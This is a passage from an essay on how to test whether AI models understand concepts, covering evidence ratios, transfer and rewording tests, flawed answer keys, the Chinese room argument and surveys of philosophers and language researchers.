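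The questions were also harder for models than an ordinary sample would be. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and they looked for failures that would seem shocking. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they occur in everyday use. Of the wrong answers, 73 percent involved visual perception. Someone with bad eyesight may miscount the mugs and still know what a mug is, so these errors may not show a lack of understanding.

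SAM was crude in that it failed at almost any question outside its scripts. The best models of late 2026 are not crude in this sense, since they rarely fail at easy questions posed in words. But they are still less reliable than their best work suggests, especially on visual tasks.

### Which tests tell the difference

A result is evidence of understanding to the extent that a system which understands is more likely to produce it than one which doesn't:

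strength of evidence = P(result, if it understands) / P(result, if it does not)

Suppose systems that can apply a concept define it correctly 99 percent of the time, and systems that can't apply it define it correctly 90 percent of the time. A correct definition then has a strength of 1.1 (99/90), which makes it almost worthless as evidence that a system can apply the concept. A test discriminates well when it is hard to pass without the ability it is meant to detect.

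A system is unlikely to have stored the answer to a new problem, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP are an extreme case. Rewording a question exposes a system that relies on a familiar phrase. The new version has to keep the meaning and change the cues, because otherwise a failure may only show that the question has become harder. Transfer is a more demanding test because the system has to use what it knows for a different kind of task, such as writing a sonnet after defining one. The network that could predict orbits but not forces failed a test of this kind.

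Errors may be the most informative kind of behaviour. A person with a mistaken idea of a haiku gets the same thing wrong each time, and a person who slips will usually see the mistake when someone points it out. If a system's answers change with details that have nothing to do with the concept, it probably has no single idea of the concept, right or wrong. A mind unlike ours might understand a subject and still make mistakes that we never would, so inconsistent answers are better evidence against understanding than strange mistakes are.

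Even a perfect score can be misleading, because the answer key may contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A model would have to give those 16 wrong answers to get full marks.

Even a perfect test score would not persuade Searle, because he stipulates that the room answers everything as a Chinese speaker would. Both probabilities in the formula are therefore equal for every question, and the strength of the evidence is always 1. Behaviour can't count against a rival explanation defined to produce the same behaviour, but it can count against ones that might actually exist, such as a lookup table, a trick with key words or a patchwork of disconnected rules. Good tests can establish understanding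 if these are the only ways to lack it, but not if following any program is also a way to lack it. A perfect score also leaves open whether the system is conscious, which matters to anyone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness.

### What specialists believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether the Chinese room understands. A large majority of those who answered chose or leaned towards "doesn't understand". This supports Searle's verdict on the room, but not necessarily his conclusion about programs. The Churchlands would have given the same answer, and so might someone thinking only of the man.

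In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing a question closer to the argument from scale. They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The researchers split almost evenly. A clearer majority agreed when the model could also learn from other kinds of data, such as images, which suggests that many of them thought grounding mattered. Most disagreed that scores on text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language. Because "some non-trivial sense" is a loose phrase, two people could give opposite answers while expecting the same things of a model.

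Both surveys took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so neither shows what specialists think of current systems. In September 2026, the magazine *Undark* published interviews with five researchers, which Antipov (2026) reports on in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* ("Is AI intelligent at all?"). The interviews give a sample of the arguments, but five hand-picked researchers can't represent the profession.

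Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus story, says that when people read fluent text, they automatically assume that somebody's thoughts lie behind it and supply the meaning themselves. This is a serious worry about the five-minute Turing test, but a much less serious one about a proof checked in Lean, because Lean checks proofs by formal rules and fluent wording doesn't affect the result.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell imagines a chatbot that tells you to fix your dishwasher by pressing the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look at the machine and probably work out which one to press. Mitchell doubts that a model that can write the instructions could always follow them in an unfamiliar kitchen. Asking it to do so would be a good test of transfer, because it would also have to connect the word "button" to a physical object.

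Anima Anandkumar, another computer scientist, defines intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to surroundings. AI systems already do both, so she sees no reason to deny that they are intelligent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that intelligence is a single ability. People use different skills for different purposes, and some interfere with each other, as when a child's urge to explore competes with getting something done.

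These researchers disagree less about what the systems can do than about which abilities should count as understanding, as Simon and Eisenstadt would have expected. Roger Schank also changed which abilities he counted. He had credited SAM with understanding stories, but by 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that no computer could understand what you told it, and that IBM's quiz-winning program Watson did not know what it was saying.
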